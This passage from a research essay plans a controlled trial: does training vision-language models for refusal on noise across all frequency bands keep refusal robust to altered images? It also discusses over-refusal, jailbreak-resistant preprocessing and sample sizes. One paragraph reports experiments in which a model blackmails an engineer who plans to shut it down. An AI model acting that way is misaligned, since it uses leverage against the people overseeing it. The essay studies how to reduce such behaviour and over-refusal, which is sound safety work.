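Wang and colleagues' training noise had almost no energy in the lowest band, so it barely tests the idea of covering the whole spectrum. Band-balanced noise would test that idea, and because photographs have roughly equal energy in each doubling of frequency, it would also disturb most of the bands in about the same proportion. But it would still be noise, and refusal training on it could fail, as training classifiers on fog noise did.

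### When safety training carries over

Shayegani and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of coverage, although it doesn't involve frequency. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse harmful requests both when users ask for an answer in words and when they ask for a box around something in an image. They then repeated the training with one form of safety data missing. The refusal rates below are for directly harmful requests, and over-refusal was measured on a separate set of harmless requests.

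| Safety data | Harmful, asks for a box | Harmful, asks for words | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 78.0% | 15.3% |
| Both forms | 96.5% | 92.9% | 24.7% |
| Words only | 1.8% | 86.5% | 27.3% |
| Boxes only | 94.2% | 95.6% | 55.0% |

Refusal carried over from boxes to words, but not the other way. The words-only version had 20 refusal examples, compared with 100 in the boxes-only version. But those 20 were enough to raise refusal in words, so the small number doesn't fully explain why refusal didn't carry over to boxes.

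Words-only training even made the model refuse fewer box requests than before, probably because the training data still included more than 1,500 harmless box requests that the model was supposed to carry out. The data had no examples of refusing a box request, so always drawing the box fit it perfectly.

Altered images could cause the same problem. A model may learn to answer whenever it detects noise if the noisy images in its safety dataset appear only with harmless requests, or to refuse if they appear only with harmful ones. *DUAL-Bench* suggests that training on noisy data may explain why a noisy background made GPT-4.1 refuse more harmless requests, though this is a guess. The developer should therefore alter harmful and harmless examples at the same rate and in the same ways, which also helps to limit the rise in over-refusal that Lu and colleagues saw during safety training.

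Text experiments at Anthropic also give a reason to test on inputs unlike the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model can misbehave to achieve a goal, for example by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well, but this only cut misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

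Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Training on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice worked better. Three million tokens of these conversations had the same effect as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model did best overall on the audits. The quality of the answers was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

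More of the same data may not help much. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, describes a small-scale run in which standard safety training lowered the misbehaviour rate only slightly and levelled off early. Kutasov and colleagues got a small but significant improvement by keeping the users' requests and adding more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the model didn't need. Altering the image while keeping the question is a similar change, so this result gives some support to augmentation in general, but not to choosing the alterations by frequency.

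### A fair trial

A fair trial would train copies of one model on the same safety examples and answers, changing only the images:

| Version | Images in the training set |
|---|---|
| No augmentation | Clean |
| Gaussian noise | Half with noise of equal strength at every frequency |
| Band-balanced noise | Half with noise from one of the four bands, chosen at random |
| General variety | Half with blur, colour changes, rotations and similar changes |

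The two noise versions should have the same norm. For the general changes, the developer can choose strengths that reduce the original model's accuracy on ordinary questions by the same amount as the noise does. Matching them by norm wouldn't be fair, because rotating a photograph changes its pixels a lot but its content very little. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) provides blur, noise, weather, digital, geometric and colour changes, most of them at three strengths. Training could use the blur, geometric and colour changes, leaving the weather and digital ones for testing.

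Four more versions would use band-balanced noise, each with a different band left out. If a model trained without the lowest band still refuses well on images altered in that band, covering every band is unnecessary. If refusal fails mainly in the missing band, whichever band that is, then covering every band matters.

**Every version should get equal training.** In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) mixed saved safety examples into later fine-tuning, which raised the number of weight updates per task from 936 to 1,032. They therefore added a control with 1,032 updates and the same batches, but with no learning from the safety examples. In the image trial, the version without augmentation should likewise process the same number of images as the others, in the same order.

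Every version should start from the same weights, because earlier training can change what a model learns from identical data. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with the same alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents about intended behaviour they had trained on beforehand.

If the developer freezes the vision encoder and trains only the language model, as Shayegani and colleagues did, any improvement has to come from how the language model uses the encoder's features. If the encoder is trained as well, refusal may improve because noisy images now produce the same features as clean ones. That would be useful, but it would repair perception rather than widen the coverage of refusal training. A separate run that also trains the encoder could test for this effect.

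**Every version should get the same test.** This can be the band-by-band refusal test with the held-out weather and digital changes added. The requests and decoding settings should be the same for every version. Gupta and Chakraborty also kept decoding settings fixed in their blur experiments.

Once the effect of the images is clear, the developer could repeat the trial, replacing stock refusals with ones that explain their reasons. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that this change could matter more than the choice of noise.

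### How many requests and training runs

Suppose one version refuses 90% of harmful requests in some band and another refuses 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, using separate requests for each version, the developer needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.85 \times 0.15\right]}{(0.9 - 0.85)^2} \approx 683$$

requests for each version. A slightly more careful formula gives 686, so about 685 is a reasonable target. Distinguishing over-refusal rates of 5% and 10% takes about 435 harmless requests for each version.

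Testing many bands requires more harmful requests. With eight comparisons, the significance level for each tightens to 0.625%, and the number of requests needed rises to about 1,110. Using the same requests for every version reduces the number needed. If two versions give different results on 10% of requests, a paired test of a single band needs only about 310.

Testing with more requests can't compensate for differences between training runs. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) reports that refusal rates varied significantly between runs in an experiment where image-generating models learned to refuse requests to draw feet. When the request used the rare phrase "secondary balance units" instead, only one of the models ever refused.

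Suppose the results of identical training runs have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With three runs of each version, the margin of error for the difference between two versions is about 7 points, no matter how many requests are used to test them. With ten runs each, it is about 3 points. Tuning a vision encoder on Robust-VLGuard took about three hours on one processor, so ten runs of all eight versions would take around 240 hours at that speed. Training the language model would take longer, but a small research group could still afford the trial.

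### Which result would justify which approach

A higher refusal rate isn't enough to justify a new dataset. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments with Mistral, a text model, training on saved refusals lowered the attack success rate by 51.1 points compared with the original model, but raised over-refusal by 53.4 points. Training the model to match its original outputs on the same examples changed each rate by about 5 points.

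The separation score used in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* is a better basis for comparing versions. Suppose a model refuses 50% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones in some band, which is a separation of 1.64. After training with Gaussian noise, it refuses 90% and 40%. After training with band-balanced noise, it refuses 85% and 8%. Gaussian noise raised refusals of harmful requests more, but it lowered the separation to 1.53, so the model had merely become stricter. Band-balanced noise raised the separation to 2.44.

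| Result | Best response |
|---|---|
| Without augmentation, refusal holds in every band the model can read | Leave the images alone |
| Band-balanced noise gives better separation than Gaussian noise and general variety, and refusal fails in whichever band is missing from training | Build safety data across the spectrum |
| General variety does as well as band-balanced noise in every band | Use broader data without targeting bands |
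| Purifying or resizing images restores refusal without augmentation | Preprocess the images |
| Reasoned refusals help more than any change to the images | Improve the answers |

Band-balanced noise would justify spectrum-spanning data only if it also helped on the held-out weather and digital changes. Otherwise the model may only have learned to handle noise. The advantage should be at least 5 points in the weakest band, with no increase in over-refusal, and should appear in a second model with a different vision encoder. Without such a result, general variety is the better choice because it already has a good record in image classifiers.

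A developer can add preprocessing to a finished model, and it can work without a diffusion model or any change to the image. *Directional Embedding Smoothing for Robust Vision Language Models* reports that adding noise to a model's token embeddings when it answers reduced the success of a wide range of jailbreaks. But preprocessing has to run on every request, and it can't restore detail that a blur has destroyed. Purification that removes high frequencies could also make small text unreadable, so a developer comparing it with new safety data should test on screenshots and documents as well as photographs.
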